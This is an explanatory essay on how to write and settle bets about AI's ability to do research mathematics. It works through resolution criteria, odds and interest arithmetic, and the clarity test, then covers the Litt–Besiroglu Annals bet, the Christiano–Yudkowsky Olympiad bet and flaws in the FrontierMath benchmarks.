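# How to Define and Settle Bets on AI's Ability to Do Research Mathematics

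## What a bet on AI mathematics consists of

A bet on AI mathematics is an agreement between two people who disagree about whether an AI system will produce a certain kind of mathematical result by a certain date. Whoever turns out to be wrong pays the other. In March 2025, for example, the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to use $100,000 of computing to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. Litt conceded in August 2026.

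People turn to bets because it is hard to hold anyone to an ordinary prediction. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observed in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. They also noted that forecasters in trouble claim that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Someone who predicts that AI will soon do real mathematics can rely on the same vagueness and the same defences. The two sides of a bet prevent this by agreeing, before the outcome is known, on resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins.

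### Adding the terms one at a time

In a bet, "AI" could mean a model that anyone can rent, an unreleased model inside a laboratory, or a large team of models. Much of the striking work of 2026 came from teams. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes systems that resemble a research group, in which many attempts run in parallel and some AI agents supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. If a sceptic pictures a chatbot and a believer pictures such a group, they are not making the same bet. Suppose they agree that any AI system counts, released or not.

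The term "real mathematics" needs a more careful definition. AI systems first drew attention in mathematics through contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for school pupils. Contest problems already have solutions, and contestants know that a few hours and standard methods will be enough. Research-level mathematics deals with questions whose answers nobody yet knows or has published. A researcher may be trying to prove a false statement, or one that needs methods nobody has developed. Success in contests has not meant success in research. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026), by the end of 2025 AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, and had earned a gold-medal Olympiad score and solved some lesser-known open problems. Research-level mathematics excludes questions with published answers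 because language models sometimes find a forgotten proof in the literature and present it as new.

The bettors must then specify whether the AI has to produce a proof or a paper. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from axioms, earlier steps or established results. A journal paper contains proofs, but it also explains why the question matters, how the result relates to earlier work and what the new idea is, and its authors answer for it to referees and editors. Until recently, the two nearly always appeared together. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof appeared without a conventional paper, as code in Lean, a programming language in which a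 computer can check every step. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that such work puts technical validity above accountability, clarity and understanding.

The autonomy clause sets out what help the AI may receive. A person can choose the problem, suggest a method, point out a mistake or rewrite the final text, and each of these weakens the claim that the AI did the work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), one of the first questions mathematicians raised was whether AI had really solved such problems on its own. In Pagel's description, a human mathematician frames the question and steers the AI.

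A bet needs separate terms for correctness and quality, since a correct proof can establish an uninteresting result. The bettors can rely on expert readers, a program such as Lean, or both to check correctness. They also need a standard for quality, and a journal's is convenient. "Annals-quality" means as good as the papers in the *Annals*, and a careful bettor specifies which year's papers, in case the journal's standard changes.

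Cost matters in a bet because a result that takes a fortune in computing is weaker evidence of what AI can do for working mathematicians. A developer pays a large sum once to train a model. Each later use takes computing time, which providers usually charge for by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. This inference cost grows with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of attempts, but it can be surprisingly low. OpenAI put the cost of each of ten proofs it released in the summer of 2026 at under $2,000. Willison (2026) reported this figure and noted that the company had applied the token prices of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to work done by another that it had not yet released. He also noted that it had not disclosed how many problems it spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. A cost cap, the most that may be spent for a result to count, therefore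 needs a rule about which prices to use and which attempts to include.

The last two terms of a bet are a deadline and a resolver. The deadline replaces "soon", so that a bettor can't avoid losing by saying the event will happen eventually. It should apply to a definite act, such as posting the paper publicly, because refereeing a long paper can take a year or more. The resolver applies the criteria, and may be a person, a panel, an institution or, for some parts of the job, a program.

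The vague claim is now roughly that, before 1 March 2030, an AI system, released or not, will write a correct number theory paper that matches the quality of those the *Annals* published in 2025. The system must receive no mathematical guidance from any person, inference must cost no more than $100,000, and a named mathematician will judge the outcome. These terms are close to those Besiroglu (2025) posted in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*.

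### Odds and what they reveal

The bettors still have to agree on stakes. Suppose the believer puts up $250 and the sceptic $750. If the paper appears, the believer gains $750, and if it does not, the believer loses $250. Write *p* for the probability that the paper appears. The believer's average gain is then

750*p* − 250(1 − *p*) = 1,000*p* − 250 dollars,

which is zero when *p* is 0.25. That figure is the break-even probability, at which neither side expects to gain or lose. The believer profits on average if the event is more than 25% likely, and the sceptic profits if it is less.

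Accepted odds show only whether a bettor thinks an event's probability is above or below a threshold, not how far above or below. If a sceptic offers 3 to 1 against the event, the threshold is 25%. A sceptic should accept these stakes whether they put the chance at 24% or 1%, and a believer should accept them at 26% or 95%, so the odds are not a forecast by either bettor. Even this inference assumes that the bettors care about the money, and some may bet for publicity or fun.

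The odds in a bet stay fixed even if a bettor's beliefs change. Litt gave Besiroglu 3 to 1 odds in March 2025. By February 2026, Litt expected to lose, as he said in a statement that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). The original stakes therefore no longer reflected his beliefs.

Long bets have a further complication, which is that money set aside for years could have been earning something elsewhere. Take the same $250 and $750, and suppose both stakes sit in an account without interest for five years while the bettors could have earned 4% a year. (The figures are an illustration and describe no actual bet.) Over five years, $1 at 4% grows to 1.04⁵, or about $1.217. The $1,000 that the winner will eventually collect is therefore worth only 1,000 ÷ 1.217, or about $822, today. The believer hands over $250 now for a chance *p* of something worth $822, and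 gains on average only if

822*p* > 250, so *p* > 30.4%.

For the sceptic, who hands over $750, the condition is

822(1 − *p*) > 750, so *p* < 8.8%.

The single threshold of 25% has become a wide range of probabilities at which people would decline the bet. Someone who thinks the event is 28% likely and someone who thinks it is 10% likely would both decline, even though their estimates differ by almost a factor of three.

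Changing the odds does not help them. At even stakes of $500 each, the believer needs a probability above 60.8% and the sceptic one below 39.2%. The gap has moved but is still 21.7 percentage points wide, because in this set-up its width always equals the interest forgone over the five years. Two people whose probabilities differ by less than that cannot find odds that suit them both. So the absence of long-dated bets on a question is poor evidence that people agree about it.

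The bettors can fix this by keeping the stakes in an account that earns interest and giving the interest to the winner. If the account also pays 4%, the break-even probability returns to 25% for both sides. The bettors can instead keep their own money until settlement. They then lose no interest, but the winner has to rely on the loser being willing to pay several years later.

### The clarity test

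This arithmetic assumes that both sides will recognise the event when it happens. They can check this by considering whether a clairvoyant who knows every future fact, but not what the bettors had in mind, could name the winner from the criteria without asking any questions.

The idea comes from decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. Analysts interview experts and turn their judgment into probabilities, which are worthless if the expert and the analyst are thinking of different quantities. In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) told interviewers to apply a clairvoyance test, which a quantity passes if a clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification. The "price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on what date, at which exchange,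 and whether the buying or the selling price was meant. They replaced it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), Howard called the test the "clarity test" and said its purpose was to make sure that "we know what we are talking about".

Forecasters adopted the test to assess pundits' claims. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock wanted public commentators to make claims clear enough to pass it, but doubted that many would volunteer. The forecasting website Metaculus now routinely requires questions to pass the test. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* gives the example of asking whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply, which fails because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. For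 such questions, the site suggests a set of narrower ones. For instance, it replaces the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about the country's place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the size of the public debt.

Without the test, bettors can end up disputing words that seem clear. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that, as the date approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", as selling or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute and tighten the wording.

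The draft bet on a number theory paper does not pass either. The clairvoyant would need to know whether choosing the problem counts as mathematical guidance, and whether the $100,000 covers failed attempts. The quality requirement is harder to settle. In Howard's later teaching, the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge of events and measurable quantities but no judgment, and so cannot say whether a paper is as good as those in the *Annals*. Naming a mathematician to resolve the question solves this, because the clairvoyant can foresee whether that person will declare in writing that the paper is good enough, but it makes the bet partly about one person's opinion.

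A bet that a clairvoyant could settle may still be a bad one. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" as failures, along with ambiguity. If the criterion were only that some journal accepts a paper written by AI, a clairvoyant could settle the bet, but a dull paper in an undemanding journal would win it. Clear criteria are easiest to write when someone already publishes the relevant data, and no one publishes a regular data series on the depth of theorems. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier attempts to automate the writing of forecasting questions relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices.

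The clairvoyant also cannot help with outcomes that neither bettor thought to ask about, and AI mathematics has produced several. Pagel, working from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, counted about three famous ones solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI. In July Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra, with what Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, described as a tweet-length equation. Howlett wrote that a few months earlier this would have earned a young mathematician a high-profile publication and a coveted job. Any mathematician can check the counterexample by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is 17 million lines of code that no human has read. Somebody drafting a bet in early 2025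 would naturally have pictured a manuscript of ordinary length that a referee could read and compare with last year's *Annals*. A tweet-length equation and a code archive are both hard to compare with anything in that journal, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the mathematics.

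## The Litt–Besiroglu bet on a $100,000 research paper

The bet grew out of an argument on X. On March 9, 2025, Daniel Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, posted a mock prophecy that AI would take everyone's job and then smell their flowers for them. He thought people were overstating what current models could do. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt said in the discussion that followed that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet, and the two worked out terms in public replies. During that exchange, Litt wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals* paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own. Since both agreed that AI would be useful to number theorists, they bet on whether it could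 do the research without them.

Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so he needed a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. He announced the bet the next day in a post that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. His median date for such papers, by which he thought they were as likely as not to exist, was "maybe just after 2030". By his own estimate he was slightly more likely to lose than to win, but he took the bet because the odds were good. With a 45% chance of winning, for example, his side of the bet would gain $200 on average. He also called the bet small and mostly symbolic.

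Litt's own estimate was lower, though perhaps not by much. When an interviewer at the research group Epoch AI later treated the 3 to 1 odds as a 25% forecast, Litt went along with it and added that 25% felt "a little bit low".

The two made Litt the only judge, although he was also one of the bettors. He knew the field, and few people outside it can tell a very good number theory paper from a merely correct one. But he stood to win $250 or lose $750 depending on his own ruling. The sums were small, and his reputation probably gave him a stronger reason than the money to rule in his own favour, because the bet was public and he was well known as a sceptic about AI mathematics.

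### Four descriptions of one bet

Besiroglu and Litt each described the bet publicly more than once, in slightly different terms each time. After his post on X, Besiroglu opened a market on Manifold, a website where people trade on predictions with play money and the price is treated as the traders' collective estimate of the probability. Litt restated the bet in the February 2026 essay that Marginal Revolution reprinted, and again in August in his interview with Be Giant.

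| | Besiroglu's post, March 2025 | Manifold market | Litt, February 2026 | Litt, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Number theory | Not stated | Number theory |
| Quality | *Annals*-quality | *Annals* papers of 2025 | The best few papers published in 2025 | *Annals* papers of 2025 |
| Cost | At most $100,000 of inference per paper | At most $100,000 of inference per paper | Comparable to human experts | Not stated |
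| Human help | Not stated | No detailed guidance on the mathematics | AI works autonomously | AI works autonomously |
| Date | In five years | March 2030 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Judge | Not stated | Litt | Litt | Litt |

Some papers would win the bet for Besiroglu under one wording but not another. If an AI wrote, for $5,000, a combinatorics paper as good as anything published in 2025, he would win under the February wording, which names no field, but not under the market's, which requires number theory. A number theory paper of ordinary *Annals* standard would satisfy the market's wording but not February's, because Litt described a paper on the level of the best few of the year. According to one trader on the market, the journal publishes around 40 papers a year, so most of them cannot be among those few.

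The restriction to number theory also made the bet harder for Besiroglu to win than the phrase "Annals-quality math paper" in the market's title suggests. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt said that models were comparatively weak in number theory and algebraic geometry. He said that when asked for a proof in algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for something similar and added a step or two, whereas in combinatorics they made a real attempt.

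The two cost limits can also give different results. Suppose an excellent number theory paper takes $150,000 of computing. It exceeds the market's cap, but it meets the February condition if human experts would have needed $200,000 to write something similar. A paper that takes $90,000 is under the cap, but it fails the February condition if human experts could have written it for $60,000. These prices are invented, but nobody knows the human price precisely. Litt told Epoch AI that the $100,000 was itself an estimate of the marginal cost of a human *Annals* paper, meaning the extra spending needed to get one more. Litt, who had written one *Annals* paper, also said that some mathematicians write about one a year at a much lower marginal cost than his own. With a fixed dollar limit, the judge doesn't have to decide which mathematician to use for comparison.

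The dates differ by only a couple of months, since "by 2030" can mean before January 2030. A paper may not have to exist by then, because the market is about what the best models of March 2030 "would be capable of", and Litt seems to have read it that way. He doubted that anyone would spend $100,000 on computing to settle the bet, but told Epoch AI that if models were producing such papers for $1,000 in 2031, that would be an "easy resolution". On this reading, evidence from after the deadline can settle the bet, presumably because a task that costs $1,000 in 2031 would have been possible for $100,000 a year earlier.

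Treating Litt's February sentence as an attempt to change the bet would be unfair, because it introduced an essay on another subject in which he said he expected to lose. The market's description is earlier and more detailed, so it is the better guide to the actual terms. But Litt was the judge, and if he had come to remember the standard as "the best few papers", he might in good faith have rejected a paper that met the standard he had agreed to.

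### What the clarifications changed

Traders on the market soon asked what the terms meant. The page lists three dated updates, each labelled as an AI summary of a comment by Besiroglu. Litt added explanations in the comments.

A condition added to the market on March 21, 2025 required the AI to do novel research, so a paper that could merely pass as research would not count. This clarified the bet for traders but did not change it. The *Annals* does not knowingly publish old results or plausible nonsense, so a paper of *Annals* quality already had to be new and correct.

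A note added two days later said that the $100,000 was in nominal dollars, with no adjustment for inflation. The effect is modest: at 3% inflation a year, $100,000 in March 2030 buys what about $86,000 bought when the bet began. But it means the cap tracks the cost of a human paper less closely, because mathematicians' salaries tend to rise with prices while the cap stays fixed.

The May 17 update mattered more. A trader had asked whether a single paper was enough or whether the AI had to show it could produce another. The market's title refers to "an" *Annals*-quality paper, while the description refers to "papers". Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's reading of the terms in reply, and the trader asked why the market's creator was doing that. Litt then replied that he understood the bet to be about a capability, and therefore about something repeatable. He said it was meant as a proxy for whether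 the best models have an "absolute advantage over top mathematicians in doing math research".

This only explained the existing terms to anyone who had read the description closely, but it raised the bar for traders who had bought YES based on the title, two months after trading opened. Litt later told Epoch AI that the requirement was meant to exclude a model that "just finds one weird example" refuting a major conjecture. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was roughly this kind of discovery, and on its own it would not have won the bet even if it had been in number theory.

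Repeatability also needed a definition. Another trader asked whether it meant that a few thousand attempts, each with its own $100,000, would yield more than one good paper, or that the average spending per good paper, failures included, would be at most $100,000. A thousand attempts at full budget that produced two good papers would meet the first definition, but at an average of $50 million per paper. A reply in the comments favoured the average but advised checking with Besiroglu, and none of the three dated updates addresses the question. The trader who raised it also pointed out that under the stricter definition, at $100,000 a paper, a year's worth of the *Annals* would cost about $4 million, and a hundred times that output would cost $400 million, well within the means of a large AI company.

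The May update also added an exception under which a single achievement of exceptional significance, such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough for YES. This was a change, because the bet otherwise required a repeatable ability. Litt's comment specified that the AI must work autonomously, but neither his comment nor the update set a cost limit for such a proof. A reader could assume that the $100,000 cap still applied, or that it would be waived for a result this important. Litt seems to have thought the exception was unlikely to be met. He told Epoch AI that he expected AI to solve none of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, on its own in the next ten years.

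Litt's last addition, made in the comments, concerned unclear cases. He did not know how the market should resolve if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped the outcome would be more obvious than that, but if it was not, he intended "to err on the side of giving the win to Tamay". This also changed the bet, because doubtful outcomes would now favor Besiroglu instead of Litt. It was Besiroglu's best protection against a judge who had bet against him, although it was only a stated intention and never became one of the market's dated updates.

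### How Litt came to concede

Litt changed his mind before the result that prompted the concession. In his February 2026 essay, he said he expected to lose and that he had been badly calibrated about what existing models could do, "let alone near-future models". He thought the error had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had been cautious.

Traders had for some time been more optimistic than the original odds implied. The price on Besiroglu's market was 63% in October 2025, 56% when his page was archived that December, and 63% again the following April, although Zvi put that month's price at around 50%. The traders were pricing a slightly different bet from the one made on X, since they knew about the Riemann exception and Litt's promise to favour Besiroglu. Even so, all these prices were at least double the 25% at which Litt would break even. One trader disagreed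 and put the chance in single digits, arguing that current models made grievous mistakes whenever a question was at all unusual and could hardly get through 25 pages of original argument without one.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which reports that an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had resolved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. One result gives an upper bound on how densely spheres can be packed in high-dimensional space. Another proves that non-sofic groups exist, which settles a central question in group theory. The problems came from geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras, combinatorics and several parts of theoretical computer science, and OpenAI listed none under number theory.

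Litt conceded within days, though the bet had more than three and a half years to run. In the post, which Zvi quotes, Litt wrote that "strictly speaking it hasn't resolved", since he thought nobody had yet seen an AI produce an *Annals*-quality number theory paper. But he said he had been wrong about what capabilities this required, and that it was "just a matter of time". He repeated to Be Giant that it had not happened and that he expected it very soon.

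He gave two reasons in that interview. The first was that progress had been faster than he expected. The second was that he had misjudged the models' weaknesses. In 2025 the models already knew far more mathematics than any person, and a human with that knowledge would have been doing excellent research. The models were not, so Litt concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he had thought, and others were unnecessary because the models' other strengths compensated.

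Litt's other reason is more relevant to how to write a bet. He had imagined that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper, but by August 2026 he considered this "definitely not true". The high-quality work that models were doing covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". The field named in a bet therefore matters, because success in combinatorics is only weak evidence of ability in number theory, and even a number theory paper leaves a model's ability in most of that field untested.

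Litt had seen part of this problem earlier, in the Epoch AI interview, where he called the bet "a very poor proxy" for the question of absolute advantage. He said that some mathematicians produce *Annals* papers far more cheaply than he does but have no absolute advantage over him, because he can prove interesting theorems that they would not. The same could be true of an AI. So he conceded a bet about papers while still doubting the broader claim it was supposed to measure. This was consistent with his promise about unclear cases, and arguably more generous. A stricter judge would have waited for a number theory paper, and one who cared mainly about absolute advantage might have hesitated even then.

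### What the concession left untested

The concession decided who owed whom $750. It is also good evidence about the likely outcome, because Litt was an expert with money and a public position on the other side, and he conceded when he could have waited. But he never had to apply the terms to an actual paper, so he did not have to say how good a number theory paper must be to match the *Annals* of 2025, or how many such papers would show that the ability was repeatable.

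He did not have to rule on human help either. OpenAI stated that its system had generated the mathematical arguments and that people had then prepared the manuscripts with the same model. Whether such a paper counts as written autonomously depends on what the people did. Some traders had worried about this, and one wrote on Besiroglu's market that, with several hundred billion dollars at stake, a company might claim a result was autonomous when people had guided it heavily in the background.

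Some later evidence suggests that repeated success was within reach. Zvi reports that within a day of the announcement, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had solved five of the ten problems with Anthropic's Fable model, using a generic prompt and no internet access. So the ability was not limited to one company's system. However, Alpöge knew that an AI had already solved these problems, an advantage that someone choosing a fresh open problem would not have.

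August's results look most decisive on the cost cap, but we learn least about that term from the concession. Willison took OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 to apply to each problem, while Zvi took it to cover all ten together. Either way it is a small fraction of $100,000, but it leaves out the work on the manuscripts and, more importantly, the failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it had not spent a lot on each.

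The average cost per result would exceed the cap only if OpenAI had failed on a great many problems. Suppose each attempt cost $2,000, whether or not it succeeded. OpenAI would then have had to try more than 500 problems to get its ten results at an average above $100,000. If the ten results cost $2,000 in total, or $200 per attempt, it would have had to try more than 5,000. OpenAI probably did not try that many, but the announcement gives no total, and a judge holding the parties to their terms would have had to ask for one.

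*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for a larger release in October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. It estimates the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model attempted about eleven problems for each published result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the average cost per result was $1,100 to $11,000.

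That average counts all 372 results equally, but the bet set a standard of quality. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics, and at least three that they place at the level of a Fields Medal, the field's best-known prize. If those 90 match the *Annals*, each cost between about $4,400 and $44,000, still under the cap. If only three are good enough, each cost between about $133,000 and $1.3 million. This second range is too high, since anyone who wanted only the greatest results would not have paid for attempts at 4,000 problems. Still, the judge cannot check the cap without first settling the standard of quality. The market's "*Annals* papers of 2025" and Litt's "best few papers published in 2025" could give different answers about cost, even with the same $100,000 limit and the same computing bill.

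The concession also created a problem for traders on Manifold. Litt was free to overlook the missing number theory paper because the $750 was his, but people who had bought NO had not agreed to overlook it. The market's description left the outcome to Litt's judgment, and in August he judged that the event had not yet happened, so they would have had a fair objection to an immediate YES. Those who had bought YES could reply that Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, but this case was not really unclear, because Litt himself had said that the paper did not exist.

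The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November gave holders of YES a better argument. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge and Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the original. Volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof, according to Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Riemann hypothesis is a problem in number theory, and Litt had given it as his example of a single result that would be enough. Someone holding NO could still dispute whether the models had worked autonomously, which depends on how much Alpöge steered them. It would be harder to object to the proof's cost, because nobody had said in May 2025 whether the exception had a cost cap.

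## Choosing the claim: a named theorem, a test score or a repeatable ability

Besiroglu's market ended up with two kinds of claim, a repeatable ability and a single great theorem. A bettor can also choose a test score, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or a percentage on a published set of problems. Nobody can directly observe the ability to do research, so bettors need an event to use as a proxy. These events differ in how clearly they settle a bet and how well they indicate the ability.

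### Named theorems

A famous theorem is the easiest event to write into a bet. Everyone agrees on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and nobody has to judge whether it is important. Less famous problems are often less clear. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that their best system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician known for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, reviewed the nine results with Adamczewski in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). They found that the results covered only seven problems and that the system had unambiguously resolved just four of them. Another depended on the meaning of "density". Two people who had bet on that problem would probably both have claimed to win, because the system disproved the claim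 on one reading and proved it on a second, while a third reading remains open.

A system can also prove a named theorem without being much good at research in general. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. The risk grows if the bet covers any theorem on a long list, because a company can try them all and announce only the ones its system proved. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Success rates can vary widely between announcements. OpenAI's October release covered only about 9% of the problems the company had posed, while Leech and colleagues put the success rate for an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%.

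A bet on a named theorem is at least as likely to err in the opposite direction, by understating AI's ability. Nearly every research mathematician would fail a test that required proving the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI as good as any of them might fail it too. A conjecture may also be false, or impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms, so a careful bettor counts a disproof as well as a proof. Even then, a sceptic who named one very hard theorem could win the bet while AI was writing half the papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*.

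### Olympiad gold

The best-known bet on a mathematics contest came out of a November 2021 exchange between Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) at 8% and gave Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. The bet covered the Olympiads of 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before one of them and be able to win gold at it within the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for testing AI on the contest. The Grand Challenge also required developers to make the AI open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and predicted only that the technical capability would exist by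 the end of 2025.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and measured it in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit if it happened. If it did not, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. The break-even probability at these stakes is 0.13 ÷ 1.13, or about 11.6%, which lies between their two forecasts.

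Christiano was more confident that AI would fail a harder test, giving it only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of these contests, which would usually be the sixth of six. He considered gold a noisier measure because solving four problems is sometimes enough to win it, and four might happen to suit a machine. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the 2015 Olympiad as an example. Its five easiest problems included two in geometry that a program could solve by laborious algebra. A specialised system might therefore have won gold with 35 points out of 42 while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem and of little use to a researcher.

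The first dispute was over the deadline. In early 2025, traders on a Manifold market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over whether a new model's result on the 2024 IMO paper would count. Some cited Yudkowsky's "end of 2025" and others Christiano's "built before the IMO". Christiano replied on the market's page that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

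Before the results came in, Christiano also posted detailed rules, which appear in another copy of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to build the system and choose its settings by July 15, 2025, and it had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. It could draft many proofs of a problem but had to submit one, and only full solutions counted. One success would be enough if a hundred companies each made one attempt, but a single company could not make a hundred attempts and report the one that won gold. Christiano would accept a company's grading of its own model if it looked defensible.

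OpenAI announced a gold-level result on July 19. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes its description of the test: two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. This met the time limit. The announcement also came within a week of the contest. Christiano had said that if it took longer, he would begin to suspect that someone had adjusted the system to fit the problems. OpenAI recruited its own graders. Google DeepMind, which announced gold two days later, had its answers marked by the Olympiad's official graders. This difference didn't matter under Christiano's rules, but a bet that required official marking would have had to rely on Google's result.

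The two companies' models were not open source, and OpenAI's was not even available to the public. A comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not plan to release a model with this level of ability "for many months". Neither result would therefore have counted under the Grand Challenge's full conditions. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes an earlier bet against Michael Vassar that used conditions similar to a Metaculus question's but dropped its open-source requirement. Its author wrote that they would much prefer the winning system to be closed.

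Manifold's market rose to 93% in July and resolved YES on December 9, after Christiano confirmed the result. Both companies' models had solved five of the six problems and failed on the sixth, a combinatorics problem of the kind Christiano had expected them to fail. These results brought about the 8% event but not the 4% event.

A contest can also miss real ability. A system that needs a full day for each problem fails the Olympiad's time limit, though a day is very little time in research. Under Christiano's rules, he would also assume a system had taken too long if it seemed to use a lot of computing and the company would not disclose its running time.

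### FrontierMath and the problem of faulty tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring many models. One of the best known in mathematics is *FrontierMath*, which Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced with hundreds of original problems that typically take specialists hours or days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers now run from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics.

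Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can mark it at once, but a model can score without proving anything, by spotting a pattern or guessing well. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) noted in *First Proof* that only 12 example problems were public, that Epoch AI had all the solutions, and that OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, had access to some of the problems and solutions. Anyone betting on an OpenAI model's score would want to know whether the score included those problems.

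In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors affecting two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. It corrected the question for one of them and retested only the models that had scored above 10%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June.

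Suppose two people had bet at the start of that year on whether a model would score 80%. If a third of the answer key was wrong, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 67%, and a model could have reached 80% only by matching some of the wrong answers. After June, the same model might have passed easily with no change in its ability. A bet on a benchmark therefore needs to name the version and state what happens if the tester corrects it.

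By September the threshold had a different problem. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. This means that some AI has solved each problem at least once, not that one model can solve them all in a single run. A loosely worded bet on "solving Tier 4" could mean either. A saturated test also can't distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is far better. Epoch AI still compares models by combining many benchmarks into an index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version. The index is useful for ranking models, but it would be hard to say what research a model scoring 180 could do.

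### Benchmarks made of open problems

Epoch AI responded by using problems that nobody has solved. According to its *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose problems for the Open Problems collection, and an editorial board that includes Litt and Bloom sorts them by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that can check a solution even though nobody has found one yet. For instance, checking whether given whole numbers satisfy an equation is easy, even when finding them is very hard. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and so far only OpenAI has.

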